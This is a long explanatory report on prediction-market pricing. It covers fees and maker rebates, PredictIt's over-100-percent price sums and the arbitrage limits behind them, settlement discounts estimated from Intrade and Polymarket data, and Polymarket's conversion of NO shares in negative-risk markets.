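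Makers then have to correct the price. The person offering shares at 50 cents can cancel and ask for more, or someone else can bid 51. Neither pays a taker fee, and Kalshi charges nothing for cancelling. Automated makers in a busy market might do this within seconds, but in a quiet market the old offers may stay up for a long time, since their owners lose nothing while nobody accepts them. A trader who bids 51 cents also needs a seller, who pays a fee too and keeps only about 49.25 cents.

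Taker fees can also narrow spreads. Makers quote wider spreads to protect themselves from traders who accept their offers just after news, and a taker fee discourages some of those trades. Polymarket also gives makers part of the fee. Its *Maker Rebates* sets a minimum of $200,000 in weighted trading volume over 30 days for the standard rebates, and gives the example of a maker in the fourth tier who receives 15 percent of the fees from their trades. On a 50-cent election share, that maker would receive 0.19 cents of the 1.25-cent fee. Even if the maker passed on the whole rebate through a better price, the fee would still leave the taker more than a cent worse off. Under Polymarket US's April schedule, the rebate equalled the fee, so makers there could have offset it entirely.

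Polymarket introduced its first taker fees for this purpose in January 2026, on markets about where a cryptocurrency's price would be 15 minutes later. Some traders had profited by buying shares before Polymarket's prices caught up with moves elsewhere. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* put the new fee at up to 3.15 percent on a 50-cent contract, more than these traders typically earned, though Polymarket's changelog gives the peak as 1.56 percent. Those trades also corrected prices, so whether the fee made prices less accurate depends on how quickly makers updated their offers. Finance Magnates reports the fee's effect on the traders' profits, but not on the accuracy of prices.

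### Prices before and after a fee change

No published study appears to compare price accuracy before and after a fee change in 2025 or 2026. The analyses of Polymarket's new fees cover revenue and trading volume instead. Dune, a blockchain data company, counted $24 million in fees over the first three months. In *Polymarket Fee Rollout*, pineanalytics estimated revenue and expected the wider fees introduced on 30 March to have little effect on trading volume.

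Two of Polymarket's fee changes would suit such a study. When it extended fees to all crypto markets on 6 March, it exempted existing markets, so researchers could compare similar questions with and without a fee over the same days. On 20 November it raised the fee on elections and cut the fee on other political questions from 4 percent to 1 percent. If taker fees delay corrections, prices on those other questions should now respond faster to minor news, relative to election prices. But Polymarket changed its maker rebates at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the fees and the rebates.

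## Why did PredictIt's prices add up to more than 100 percent?

During the 2016 election campaign, the prices of PredictIt's presidential candidates added up to well over $1, although only one of them could win. The fee on winning shares explains part of the excess. The rest came from the collateral that PredictIt required and from a cap on how much each person could trade. In late 2015 PredictIt changed its collateral rule but not the fee or the cap, so it is possible to estimate roughly how much the collateral had mattered.

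### The rules in 2015

In 2015, PredictIt already charged fees of 10 percent on profits and 5 percent on withdrawals, and had an $850 cap per contract. The CFTC's terms also limited each contract to 5,000 traders at once. Schmitz and Rothschild (2019), in *Understanding market functionality and trading success*, add that PredictIt blocked automated trading and checked that each person had only one account.

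PredictIt also required collateral for each contract separately. A trader who bought NO on several candidates for the same office paid the full price of every share, even though at most one of them could lose.

PredictIt's fees made even very large errors barely worth correcting. One of its markets was on the winner of the 2016 Republican caucuses in Iowa, the first vote in the contest for the party's nomination. Schmitz and Rothschild found that the 14 candidates' prices at one point added up to more than $2, when they should have added up to $1. Suppose the bids had added up to exactly $2. Buying NO on all 14 would have cost $12, and at least 13 of the shares would have paid $1 each, for a gain of $1. The profit fee would have taken up to 20 cents of that. Withdrawing the remaining $12.80 would have cost another 64 cents, leaving $12.16. The trader would have earned 1.3 percent, possibly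 after months of waiting.

A trader could do better by ignoring the longshots, since a NO share on a 2-cent candidate ties up 98 cents to earn 2. Sethi (2015), in *The Price Impact of Margin-Linked Shorts*, gives an example from the Republican nomination market. NO shares on Rubio, Bush, Trump, Fiorina and Carson cost $3.91 together, and at least four of the five had to pay $1 each. Sethi writes that there was no risk of loss, which is true before fees. After the profit fee, if one of the five won the nomination, the trade made money only if that candidate had been trading above 19 cents.

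### Selling all eight candidates

By the following spring PredictIt had introduced netting, which it called margin linking. Traders now had to put up only the most they could lose across all the linked contracts in a market. Prices were still too high, however. The bids that Stershic and Gujral recorded in the presidential market at 5:40 p.m. on 6 April 2016 added up to $1.21.

Buying NO on all eight candidates cost $6.79 and was sure to pay at least $7, a gain of at least 21 cents before fees. The profit fee reduced that gain by an amount that depended on who won.

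| Winner | Bid for YES | Cost of NO | Gain on the whole set after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 60¢ | 40¢ | 14.9¢ |
| Trump | 19¢ | 81¢ | 10.8¢ |
| Cruz | 14¢ | 86¢ | 10.3¢ |
| Sanders | 13¢ | 87¢ | 10.2¢ |
| Kasich | 6¢ | 94¢ | 9.5¢ |
| Ryan | 4¢ | 96¢ | 9.3¢ |
| Romney | 3¢ | 97¢ | 9.2¢ |
| Biden | 2¢ | 98¢ | 9.1¢ |
| Anyone else | – | – | 108.9¢ |

The trader gains least if Biden, the cheapest candidate, wins, because the fee then applies to all the more profitable shares. The guaranteed gain is therefore 9.1 cents a set, less than half of the 21 cents.

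Stershic and Gujral show that a trader could keep more of the profit, and earn the same amount whoever won, by buying slightly more NO shares on the expensive candidates. With 1.062 NO shares on Clinton for each one on Biden, and amounts in between for the others, the trade earned 13.0 cents.

The $850 cap limited how many times anyone could make this trade. NO shares on Biden cost 98 cents each, so a trader could hold only 867 of them. Selling equal numbers of shares in every candidate would have made about $79 in total, and the weighted version about $113, if enough people were bidding at those prices.

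Netting made even this trade possible. Under the old rule, 867 sets would have locked up $5,887 until after the November election. Withdrawing that money and the profit would have cost nearly $300, so anyone who deposited money just to make this trade would have lost money. With netting, PredictIt returned everything above the worst-case loss, so the trader needed almost no capital.

### Why the sum could stay near $1.11

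The point at which this trade stops paying follows from the same arithmetic. Let *S* be the sum of the bids, *f* the fee and *b* the lowest bid. Selling one share of everything gains *S* − 1 before the fee. If the cheapest candidate wins, the winning NO shares have made *S* − *b* between them, and PredictIt takes a fraction *f* of that. The trade is certain to make money only if

$$S-1-f(S-b)>0 \quad\text{or}\quad S>\frac{1-fb}{1-f}$$

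PredictIt's lowest possible price was 1 cent, and large fields usually had a candidate trading at that price. With the lowest price *b* at 0.01 and the fee on profits *f* at 0.10, the limit is 0.999/0.9, or $1.11. If the candidates' prices added up to less than that, a trader who sold an equal number of shares in every candidate risked a loss.

Sethi (2016), in *Fee-Structure Distortions in Prediction Markets*, found the same problem in PredictIt's market on which party would win the presidency, four days after the trade above. The probabilities implied by the last trades added up to 108 percent. Buying NO on all three outcomes cost $1.96 and was sure to pay $2 before fees, but if neither major party won, the fee would be about 10 cents, turning the 4-cent gain into a loss.

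Sethi also points out that how far the total can exceed 100 percent depends on how lopsided the race is. If two outcomes each trade at 53 cents, buying NO on both costs 94 cents and the fee is just over 5 cents, so the trade is profitable and the prices can't last. If they trade at 99 and 10 cents, buying NO on both costs 91 cents, but the fee takes the whole gain if the outsider wins, so Sethi concludes that those prices could last.

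That holds only for traders who buy equal numbers of NO shares on each candidate. Someone who buys 110 NO shares on the favourite at 1 cent and 100 on the outsider at 90 cents pays $91.10, and makes about $8 after the fee whichever candidate wins. In the eight-candidate market, buying in the right proportions lowers the break-even sum from $1.11 to about $1.07. With enough traders doing this, the fee alone could not have kept the sum of prices at $1.10. Most people probably didn't work out the proportions, and those who did soon reached the cap.

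A commission on net winnings would have removed the problem, because the gain on each set after the fee would have been

$$(1-f)(S-1)$$

which is positive whenever the bids add up to more than $1. On 6 April the seller would have kept 18.9 of the 21 cents, with no need for weights, and would have had a reason to go on selling until the excess was gone. Both Sethi and Stershic and Gujral suggested this. Sethi noted that PredictIt could leave its collateral system as it was and simply refund the difference when each market closed. It would have earned less from each trade, though Sethi expected more trading to make up part of the loss.

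### What the cap did

The cap applied to dollars, so people could buy far more shares of a longshot than they could sell. At 2 cents, $850 buys 42,500 YES shares on Biden, while a seller reaches the cap at 867 NO shares. It would take 49 sellers at the cap to match one buyer who spent the full $850. Hardly anyone would put that much on a 2-cent candidate, but even a $50 purchase takes nearly three sellers to match.

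The cap also kept professionals out. Schmitz and Rothschild argue that no trading firm could justify the fixed cost of joining an exchange with such low limits and high fees, so everyone on PredictIt was an individual trading for themselves. On Intrade, by contrast, one account traded close to four million contracts during the 2012 presidential campaign and made $62,000. Sethi reports that it typically sold contracts on several candidates at the same instant, which nobody could do by hand.

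The Iowa Electronic Markets had an even tighter cap, $500 for a trader's whole account, but it hindered arbitrage much less. When prices there added up to more than $1, a trader could buy a complete set of contracts from the exchange for $1 and sell the contracts in it separately. The trader then held nothing that counted towards the cap and could repeat the trade. On PredictIt, the seller had to keep the NO shares, which counted towards the $850 cap until the trader closed the position or the market settled. The Iowa markets also charged no trading fees, allowed automated trading and let prices move in steps of a tenth of a cent.

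Stershic and Gujral counted how often the prices on each exchange were too high.

| Market | Days covered | Sum above $1.10 | Sum above $1.20 | Gain after fees above 10¢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredictIt 2016, president | 782 | 640 | 433 | 407 |
| PredictIt 2016, Republican nominee | 664 | 479 | 391 | 380 |
| PredictIt 2016, Democratic nominee | 664 | 347 | 271 | 250 |
| Iowa 2016, president | 707 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
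| Iowa 2016, Republican nominee | 176 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Iowa 2016, Democratic nominee | 183 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| PredictIt 2020, president | 462 | 289 | 0 | 0 |
| PredictIt 2020, Republican nominee | 462 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PredictIt 2020, Democratic nominee | 462 | 349 | 31 | 14 |

The presidential markets are the fairest comparison because they ran over nearly the same two years. The Iowa nomination markets didn't open until January 2016, after PredictIt's worst period had ended. They also had far fewer contracts. Iowa listed two Democrats and four Republicans by name, plus a "rest of field" contract in each market, while PredictIt listed ten Democrats and 21 Republicans. A long list of candidates raises the total by itself, because no contract can trade below one cent.

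Although the bids on all the candidates for the 2020 Democratic nomination added up to more than $1.10 on three days in four, selling a set of contracts, one on each candidate, would seldom have earned more than 10 cents. PredictIt's prices were still wrong, but traders no longer had much to gain by correcting them, which is roughly what we would expect given the fee.

### Before and after netting

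Stershic and Gujral also tried to measure the effect of netting. They ran a regression on 3,592 daily observations from eight PredictIt markets. It estimated how the gain from selling one share of every contract in a market, after the profit fee, varied with each of three factors while holding the other two fixed. The factors were the day's trading volume, the number of candidates with a price above zero, and whether the date fell before or after 1 October 2015.

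The gain was 54.7 cents a share lower after that date, which, given how the fee works, corresponds to a fall of about 61 cents in the sum of the prices. The gain was 3.7 cents higher for each additional candidate and 2.4 cents higher for every tenfold increase in daily trading volume. The extra volume may have come from newcomers buying their favourites while the arbitrageurs were already at their caps, since more arbitrage would be expected to reduce the gain.

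The 54.7 cents is a rough estimate of the effect of netting. The regression compares prices before and after netting, so the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed around the same time, such as traders learning how the exchange worked. Two of the eight markets opened in the second half of 2016 and have no data from before the change. The reported margin of error, about 1.2 cents, is probably too small, because prices that stay too high for a year are closer to one long episode than to hundreds of independent observations.

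The prices are also approximate, because Stershic and Gujral had no record of past bids. They used the day's closing price, or a cent below the day's high if that was lower, and found that this gave smaller gains than two standard ways of estimating bids. But the last trade in a quiet contract might be hours old, and you can't tell from a closing price how many shares anyone could have sold. On the other hand, they assumed equal-sized sales throughout, which understates what a careful trader could earn.

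One of their dates also looks wrong. They put the largest gain, $1.70 a share in the Republican nomination market, in February 2016, but by their own account arbitrage in that market had generally stopped being profitable after December 2015. A date before netting began would fit much better.

Schmitz and Rothschild provide better evidence that netting mattered, because PredictIt introduced it to the Democratic caucus market on 22 October 2015 and to the Republican one on 1 December. In the Republican market, the sum of the prices fell from a peak of over $2 to between $1.10 and $1.20 after the change, and the Democratic market responded similarly to its own. Greater skill among traders alone would not explain why the two markets changed on different dates. The timing isn't exact, since PredictIt gave several weeks' notice and prices began to fall before netting took effect. Sethi had predicted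 the drop on the day of the announcement.

Netting therefore seems to have removed most of the excess, and the remaining 10 to 20 cents is about what one would expect from the fee and the cap.

### Who was paying too much

The prices were too high because some traders kept overpaying for YES shares, and they stayed too high because fees, caps and collateral kept other traders from correcting them. PredictIt gave Schmitz and Rothschild every order and trade in the two Iowa caucus markets, with anonymous account numbers, so they could see which accounts were overpaying. Of the 6,160 traders, 61 percent bought only YES shares, 17 percent bought only NO, and the rest bought both.

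Most of the YES buyers could have made the same bet on better terms. In the earlier example of an expensive order book, the bids for Adams, Brown and Clark were 52, 33 and 21 cents. A trader who wants to back Adams can buy YES at 54 cents, gaining 46 cents if Adams wins and losing 54 if he doesn't. The trader could instead buy NO on both Brown and Clark for $1.46. If Adams wins, both shares pay $1 and the trader gains 54 cents. If Brown or Clark wins, only one share pays and the trader loses 46 cents. The second bet is 8 cents better in every case, and it is still better after a 10 percent fee. Without netting, though, it ties up $1.46 instead of 54 cents.

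Schmitz and Rothschild compared every purchase with its equivalent in this way. After netting began, 88 percent of the YES purchases that accepted an existing offer in the Democratic market, and 90 percent in the Republican market, cost more than the matching set of NO shares, counting spreads and the fee. Working out the exact set takes some mathematics, but they note that traders would have done nearly as well by simply buying only NO whenever the YES prices added up to more than $1.

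Traders counted as efficient if at least three quarters of their volume went through the cheaper route. About 30 percent qualified. Efficient traders earned returns 14 percentage points higher than the others in the Democratic market and 15 points higher in the Republican one, after allowing for how much they had at stake and whether they traded in and out. Having more money at stake was associated with better returns only in the Democratic market. These are correlations from two markets, and people who understand the order book may well be better forecasters too. But the same people tended to be efficient in both markets. Of those who traded in both, 66 percent got the same classification each time, compared with 58 percent if the labels had been random.

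Backing Adams by buying NO on every other candidate pushes the sum of the prices down, while buying YES on Adams pushes it up. If enough of PredictIt's customers had understood that buying NO could be cheaper, they would have lowered the total as arbitrageurs do, at no extra cost to themselves. Schmitz and Rothschild suggested that PredictIt point out the cheaper trade on its confirmation page or make it automatically.

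### Did it make the forecasts worse?

These measurements show that PredictIt's prices were inconsistent with each other and so could not all be right, but they don't show which prices were wrong or by how much.

The usual correction is to divide each price by the total. For 6 April 2016, this turns Clinton's 60 cents into a probability of just under 50 percent. The method assumes that every price was too high by the same proportion, which is doubtful because longshots were the hardest to sell under the cap. If only the other seven candidates were overpriced, Clinton's 60 cents was right, and dividing by the total made her probability about ten points too low.

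An exchange with incoherent prices can still do well on other measures. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* quotes a study of more than 2,500 markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign, which found that 93 percent of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket. Beating chance is a crude test, and the exchanges did not all list the same questions, so PredictIt's may have been easier. Crane and Strumpf scored PredictIt last of the three on the presidential race.

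### PredictIt's rules now

PredictIt's fees were still the same in early 2026, and Schmitz and Rothschild wrote in 2019 that all of its markets at the time used netting. If PredictIt still applies the fee to each winning share separately, the limit for equal-sized selling is still $1.11. The position cap is less certain. Prediction Markets World, an anonymous website, gave it as $850 in May 2026, but that is weak evidence for a rule that PredictIt or the CFTC could have changed since the 2024 election. A higher cap would let each arbitrageur sell more but would not change the price sum at which selling stops being profitable. Zitzewitz (2026) returned to PredictIt in October in *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency*.

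## What does it cost to lock up money until an event is settled?

Polymarket had no cap like PredictIt's and charged no taker fees until January 2026, so its earlier prices show the effect of waiting for payment more clearly. Gebele and Matthes note that in a 2025 market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, NO traded at around 96 cents for months. A trader who bought at that price made only about 4.2 percent after leaving the money on Polymarket for most of the year, so even someone certain of the outcome could have had better uses for it. The price therefore need not mean that traders saw a 4 percent chance of the Second Coming.

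The market duly settled NO. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) put the total bet at about $3.3 million. (The two returns are consistent, since 4.2 percent over nine months is about 5.6 percent a year.)

In the forum post *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman looked at the market as it stood three days after it opened, when YES was trading at about 3 cents. A trader could have earned about $13,000 by betting on NO, but only by locking up more than $1 million until the end of the year. The same money would have earned more in US Treasury bonds.

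This explains why nobody pushed YES down to zero, but not why anyone bought it. Some buyers may have been joking. Neyman preferred the theory of Jesse Richardson, a Polymarket trader, that YES buyers expected NO holders to need cash later in the year and sell their shares cheaply, which would raise the price of YES. This had happened in the 2024 election. Kamala Harris traded at about 0.3 cents in safe Republican states like Kentucky a week before the election and at about 1.5 cents on election day, because people who had bet against her wanted their money for other bets. A commenter on the post added that Polymarket pays traders to keep offers open and, at extreme prices, requires offers on both sides, so some people bid for YES just to collect the reward. In the 2026 version of the market, the price rose because a second market had opened on whether the first would go above 5 percent, according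 to Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket*.

As long as somebody wants YES, though, its price depends mostly on how small a return NO buyers will accept for waiting.

### Why waiting pulls prices towards 50 cents

The prices of YES and NO add up to about $1 even when settlement is far off, because traders can exchange the pair for a dollar at any time. A delay therefore can't lower both prices. If waiting pushes the favourite down to 96 cents, it also holds the longshot up at 4 cents. At 50 cents, waiting costs both sides the same, so the delay doesn't move the price.

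In a 2012 paper, Antweiler traced the bias to the unequal amounts that the two sides put at risk. Suppose a YES share is worth 20 cents. If it trades at 18 cents, a YES buyer expects to make 2 cents on 18, or 11.1 percent. If it trades at 22 cents, a NO buyer expects to make 2 cents on 78, or 2.6 percent. Traders who could earn 5 percent elsewhere over the same period would correct the low price but not the high one. They would leave any price from 19.0 to 23.8 cents alone, a range that extends much further above the true value than below it.

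The model behind this, as Maresca sets it out, also describes how much people buy. Let *r* be the outside return and *T* the wait, and define

$$\psi = 1-e^{-rT}$$

which is the part of a dollar's value that the wait takes away. At a price *p*, a trader with belief *q* buys YES or NO in proportion to

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p-\psi}\ \text{ (YES)} \qquad \ln\frac{p-\psi}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\ \text{ (NO)}$$

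and buys neither if both are negative. Take two equally rich and equally cautious traders, one who thinks the chance is 90 percent and one who thinks it is 64 percent. With no wait, they would trade equal amounts at 80 cents. If the wait takes 5 percent off the value of a dollar, the optimist wants 35 percent fewer shares at that price and the pessimist only 8 percent fewer. The price has to fall to 78.4 cents before they match again.

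Page and Clemen model impatience instead. Their traders are risk-neutral, have equal budgets, and value a dollar paid at settlement at 1/*β* of a dollar today. A trader who gives the event probability *q* spends the whole budget on YES if *q* is above *βp*, where *p* is the price, spends it all on NO if *q* is below 1 − *β*(1 − *p*), and otherwise doesn't trade. With *β* at 1.1 and a price of 80 cents, traders stay out if their probability is between 78 and 88 percent, a range that extends 8 points above the price but only 2 below it.

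The price falls because more traders have beliefs just above 80 percent than just below it. The band is also wider on the YES side, but the same budget buys four times as many NO shares at 20 cents as YES shares at 80, and for small discounts this exactly cancels the difference in width. With equal budgets, 80 percent of traders have to be YES buyers for the market to balance at 80 cents, even without a wait, so the typical belief is already higher than the price. Page and Clemen prove that a small discount then moves the price further towards 50 cents if beliefs cluster symmetrically around a single peak.

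Substituting *β* = 1/(1 − *ψ*) shows that the two models have the same no-trade band. Outside that band, Antweiler's traders buy less as the wait gets longer, while Page and Clemen's either spend their whole budget or drop out. Waiting is costly in Antweiler's model because the money could be earning a return elsewhere, whereas Page and Clemen's *β* can be high for someone who has no investments but wants to bet again soon.

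The predicted errors can be large. Maresca extended Antweiler's model to traders who could also buy company shares. In the extended model, a contract on an event two years away with a 5 percent chance of happening trades at about 11.5 cents.

### The evidence from Intrade

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 512,612 trades from 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007. Nearly all of these markets lasted more than a month. They grouped linked markets, such as those on the same election, into 597 competitions and drew ten trades at random from each so that presidential races would not dominate the sample. Then they estimated how often contracts at each price paid out.

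| Price | All markets | Political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Longshots were too expensive and favourites too cheap, and the bias was stronger in trades made more than 100 days before expiry. This was true of both political and non-political markets. A separate regression also found that the bias grew with the time left, while trading volume made no significant difference. (The regression can't be pushed very far. Maresca extrapolated it to two years and got errors of more than 30 points.)

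The direction of the bias fits the theory, but ordinary interest rates do not easily explain its size. A contract that costs 80 cents and pays 87.4 percent of the time returns just over 9 percent on average. The markets lasted 205 days on average, so even someone who bought on the first day would have earned about 17 percent a year. For political contracts, the same calculation gives about 23 percent. Some skilled traders may have needed returns that high, and fees and the risk of Intrade failing would have raised the return every trader needed. If traders did not need that much, something besides the wait was distorting prices. The bias was present even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000.

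The model also fails at extreme prices. If everyone could earn 5 percent elsewhere, nobody should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract with a year to run. People on Intrade did pay more, and prices very close to 0 and $1 were about right. Page and Clemen suggest that the remaining traders at those prices were betting for fun or wanted to influence the published odds.

Traders may also know less about distant events. Maresca warns that much of the apparent mispricing in long markets may be genuine uncertainty. Uncertainty makes forecasts less accurate, but it doesn't by itself make 80-cent contracts pay out 87 percent of the time. Traders would also have to underestimate how much they know.

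### Measuring the discount on Polymarket

Gebele and Matthes tried to separate waiting from doubt. They write the price as

$$P = q \times D(\tau)$$

where *q* is the probability and *D*(*τ*) is what a certain dollar is worth today if it arrives in *τ* days. The gap between the price and a dollar then has two parts:

$$1-P = (1-q) + q\,(1-D)$$

The first term is doubt about the outcome and the second is the settlement discount.

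A trader's money stays locked up until the venue pays, which can be after everyone knows the answer. On Polymarket, somebody proposes a result, and the venue pays if nobody disputes it within two hours. Some holders sell rather than wait even that long. Gebele and Matthes describe a market on whether Russia would capture a railway station in Kostyantynivka by 31 August 2025. Once the answer was clearly no, holders of NO sold at 99.9 cents to people willing to wait for the last tenth of a cent. The most successful buyer in trades of this kind made about $23,600 from nearly 35,000 trades, typically waiting about an hour.

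To estimate *D* for longer waits, Gebele and Matthes looked for contracts whose outcomes nobody seriously doubted. From the 323,342 markets that Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025, they kept those that ran for at least two weeks, had some trading, and had one side priced at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They then dropped markets whose prices later reversed sharply and those where traders could convert NO shares early, which left fewer than 9,000.

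They then took the highest prices at each length of wait, on the reasoning that these contracts carry the least doubt, so most of what still separates them from a dollar is the discount. A price converts to a yearly rate by

$$\text{yearly rate} = P^{-365/\tau}-1$$

A share priced at 98 cents with 180 days until settlement, for example, implies a return of 4.2 percent a year. The implied rate averaged 3.06 percent when calculated from only the highest price for each number of days left. Slightly less strict cut-offs, at the lowest 0.1 and 0.5 percent of implied rates, gave 4.36 and 6.89 percent.

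The rates were highest for very short waits, levelled off at about 20 days, and rose again to a lower peak at around 230 to 260 days. The rates for very short waits are unreliable because Polymarket's price steps are too coarse. With a bid of 99.9 cents and an ask of $1, the midpoint is 99.95 cents, and a gain of 0.05 cents in one day compounds to 20 percent a year.

There is only weak evidence that the discount follows interest rates elsewhere, as it should if it is the return that traders give up. Before the 2024 election, the correlation with lending rates on Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, was 0.30 for the implied 90-day rate and 0.18 for the 180-day rate. The relationship weakened around the election. Correlations with US Treasury yields were also weak.

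### How much of the error disappears?

Gebele and Matthes next compared every daily price of at least 90 cents in their sample with what the share eventually paid. The payment exceeded the price by about 6.1 cents more for each extra year of waiting. They then divided each price by the estimated *D* and repeated the comparison.

| Discount used | Average yearly rate | Excess payment per extra year | Fall |
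|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.1¢ | – |
| From the highest prices | 3.06% | 3.2¢ | 47.8% |
| From the 0.1 percent cut-off | 4.36% | 2.4¢ | 60.2% |
| From the 0.5 percent cut-off | 6.89% | 0.8¢ | 87.6% |

The last of these slopes is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount from four fifths of the events and applied it to the rest, the slope fell by 56 to 93 percent, so the result doesn't depend on fitting and testing the discount on the same events.

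The range of 48 to 88 percent mostly reflects the choice of discount rate. Discounting a near-certain dollar at 3 percent a year removes about 3 cents of a 6-cent gap, and discounting it at 7 percent removes nearly all of it. Plausible rates are therefore high enough to explain much of the pattern, but the calculation doesn't establish which rate is correct.

The correction does much less for forecasts in general. For prices more than 180 days from settlement, it reduced the calibration error (the average squared gap between price and frequency) by 20 percent, so the typical gap fell from 7.0 points to 6.3. The Brier score improved by only 0.6 percent, from 0.1070 to 0.1063.

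Adjusting prices for the discount barely changes the Brier score because most of the score comes from uncertainty that no price adjustment can remove. If an event has a 90 percent chance and trades at 86 cents, the expected Brier score is 0.0916, and correcting the price completely lowers it to 0.09. Prices far from settlement in the sample scored more than three times worse than those within 30 days of it (0.107 against 0.032), and adjusting for the discount closed less than 1 percent of that difference. The earlier prices are less accurate mainly because events are harder to predict further ahead.

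### When doubt looks like a discount

The method assumes that the highest-priced contracts are practically certain to pay out. A share at 97.5 cents with 180 days left implies an annual rate of 5.3 percent if the outcome is certain, but only 3.1 percent if there is a 1 percent chance it fails. That difference is more than half the gap between the lowest and highest estimates. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any remaining doubt biases their rates upwards.

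They checked some of the contracts by hand. Besides the Second Coming, these covered whether the Earth is flat, whether US inflation would reach 8.1 or 10.1 percent in 2025, and whether the United States would default on its debt by 2027. Insurance against a US default cost roughly 0.15 percent a year at the time, much less than a discount of several percent. These examples are convincing, but they are a handful of selected cases.

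The sample also leaves out markets whose prices later reversed, which is a more serious problem. Suppose 100 contracts trade at 95 cents and five of them fail, so the price was right. If those five are excluded because their prices collapsed, the remaining 95 all pay a dollar and seem to have been 5 cents too cheap. Prices have more time to collapse on contracts with longer to run, so the exclusion could create some of the link between waiting and underpricing. The test on held-out events doesn't correct for this, because those events went through the same filter.

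This problem affects the yearly rates less because they come from prices rather than outcomes. Of the three, 3.06 percent should reflect the least doubt, but it uses only the highest price at each wait, which may be an old quote that nobody could have traded on.

### How to adjust a price

Suppose NO trades at 96 cents with nine months until payment. At 4.36 percent a year, a dollar in nine months is worth

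$$D = \frac{1}{1.0436^{0.75}} = 0.9685$$

Dividing 0.96 by 0.9685 gives a 99.1 percent chance of NO, so the chance of YES is 0.9 percent rather than 4 percent. The lowest of the three rates gives a 1.8 percent chance of YES. The highest gives a chance of NO above 100 percent, which Gebele and Matthes cap at 100 percent.

The division only makes sense for the favourite. Dividing the 4-cent YES price by 0.9685 would raise it to 4.1 percent, further from the true probability. If YES and NO both trade at 50 cents, dividing both prices would give probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent.

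The upper edge of the no-trade band is *P*/*D*, the belief at which buying the favourite just breaks even. The lower edge is 1 − (1 − *P*)/*D*. The table shows the beliefs compatible with each price at 4.36 percent a year, leaving out fees and spreads.

| Price | One month | Six months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50¢ | 49.8–50.2% | 48.9–51.1% | 47.8–52.2% | 43.2–56.8% |
| 80¢ | 79.9–80.3% | 79.6–81.7% | 79.1–83.5% | 77.3–90.9% |
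| 90¢ | 90.0–90.3% | 89.8–91.9% | 89.6–93.9% | 88.6–100% |
| 96¢ | 96.0–96.3% | 95.9–98.1% | 95.8–100% | 95.5–100% |

For a near-certain contract, the top of the range is usually the better estimate, because steady demand for the longshot keeps the favourite at the price where informed buyers only just break even. For less lopsided contracts it's safer to use the whole range. If a single number is necessary, the midpoint is

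$$\tfrac12+\frac{P-\tfrac12}{D}$$

which turns 80 cents with a year to run into 81.3 percent and leaves 50 cents unchanged. Within a month of payment, the adjustment is too small to bother with.

A rate of about 4 percent won't always apply. In June 2024, contracts on Democrats winning Kentucky traded at 6.5 cents, though Neyman thought their chance was about 1 percent. Betting against them offered a fairly safe return of about 16 percent a year, but traders passed it up to keep cash for other election bets. Gebele and Matthes find that implied rates were high in Polymarket's early years and fell from late 2024 as more people traded near-certain contracts. The discount is also smaller in markets where traders can convert NO shares into cash early, and apparently on Kalshi, which pays interest on open positions.

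## What happens when a market frees collateral before the event is settled?

In what it calls negative-risk markets, Polymarket lets traders exchange NO shares for cash long before anyone knows the result. These markets have several possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Gebele and Matthes left them out when they estimated the settlement discount. Negative-risk markets made up 30 percent of all the markets Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025, but 76 percent of the long-running markets in which one side looked nearly certain. Most near-certain shares on Polymarket should therefore trade at a smaller discount than the one in the previous section.

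### How NO shares become cash

Suppose a trader holds NO on Adams and NO on Brown in the three-way election. Adams and Brown can't both win, so at least one of the shares will pay $1, and both will if Clark wins.

| Winner | NO on Adams pays | NO on Brown pays | Total | $1 plus YES on Clark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Brown | $1 | 0 | $1 | $1 |
| Clark | $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

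One dollar of the payment is certain, and the rest depends only on whether Clark wins. Polymarket therefore exchanges the two NO shares for $1 in cash and a YES share on Clark. This doesn't change the total the trader receives, whoever wins, but the trader gets a dollar of it immediately.

This works for any number of outcomes. Let *Y* and *N* be what the YES and NO shares on an outcome pay, so that *N* = 1 − *Y*. For a group *S* of *m* outcomes,

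$$\sum_{k\in S} N_k = m-\sum_{k\in S} Y_k = (m-1)+\sum_{j\notin S} Y_j$$

The last step holds because a set of one YES share on each outcome pays exactly $1. A trader who hands in one NO share on each of *m* outcomes gets *m* − 1 dollars and a YES share on each of the other outcomes. A single NO share therefore releases no cash. In an example from Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets*, one NO share on "Other" becomes a YES share on Trump and a YES share on Harris. A trader who hands in a NO share on each of the *n* outcomes in the market gets *n* − 1 dollars and has no shares left to settle.

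Polymarket can pay early because the NO shares it takes back were claims on money it already holds. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the NegRiskAdapter Smart Contracts* (2024), an audit of the program that does the conversion, includes an example that fits our three candidates. Traders deposit $300 to create 100 YES and 100 NO shares on each candidate. One of them hands in 100 NO shares on Adams and 100 on Brown, and receives $100 and 100 new YES shares on Clark. Polymarket now holds $200, which is exactly what it will owe whoever wins. If Clark wins, it owes $200 on the 200 YES shares on Clark. If Adams or Brown wins, it owes $100 on the winner's YES shares and $100 on the NO shares on Clark.

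The exchange is fair only if no unlisted candidate can win. Suppose Polymarket adds a fourth candidate, Davis, after the conversion, and Davis wins. The original pair of NO shares would have paid $2, but the trader who converted them has $1 and a worthless YES share on Clark. The other dollar stays in the program, where nobody can claim it. ChainSecurity raised a related problem with markets in which no listed outcome happens. Polymarket accepted that risk, replying that users know their position before and after they convert.

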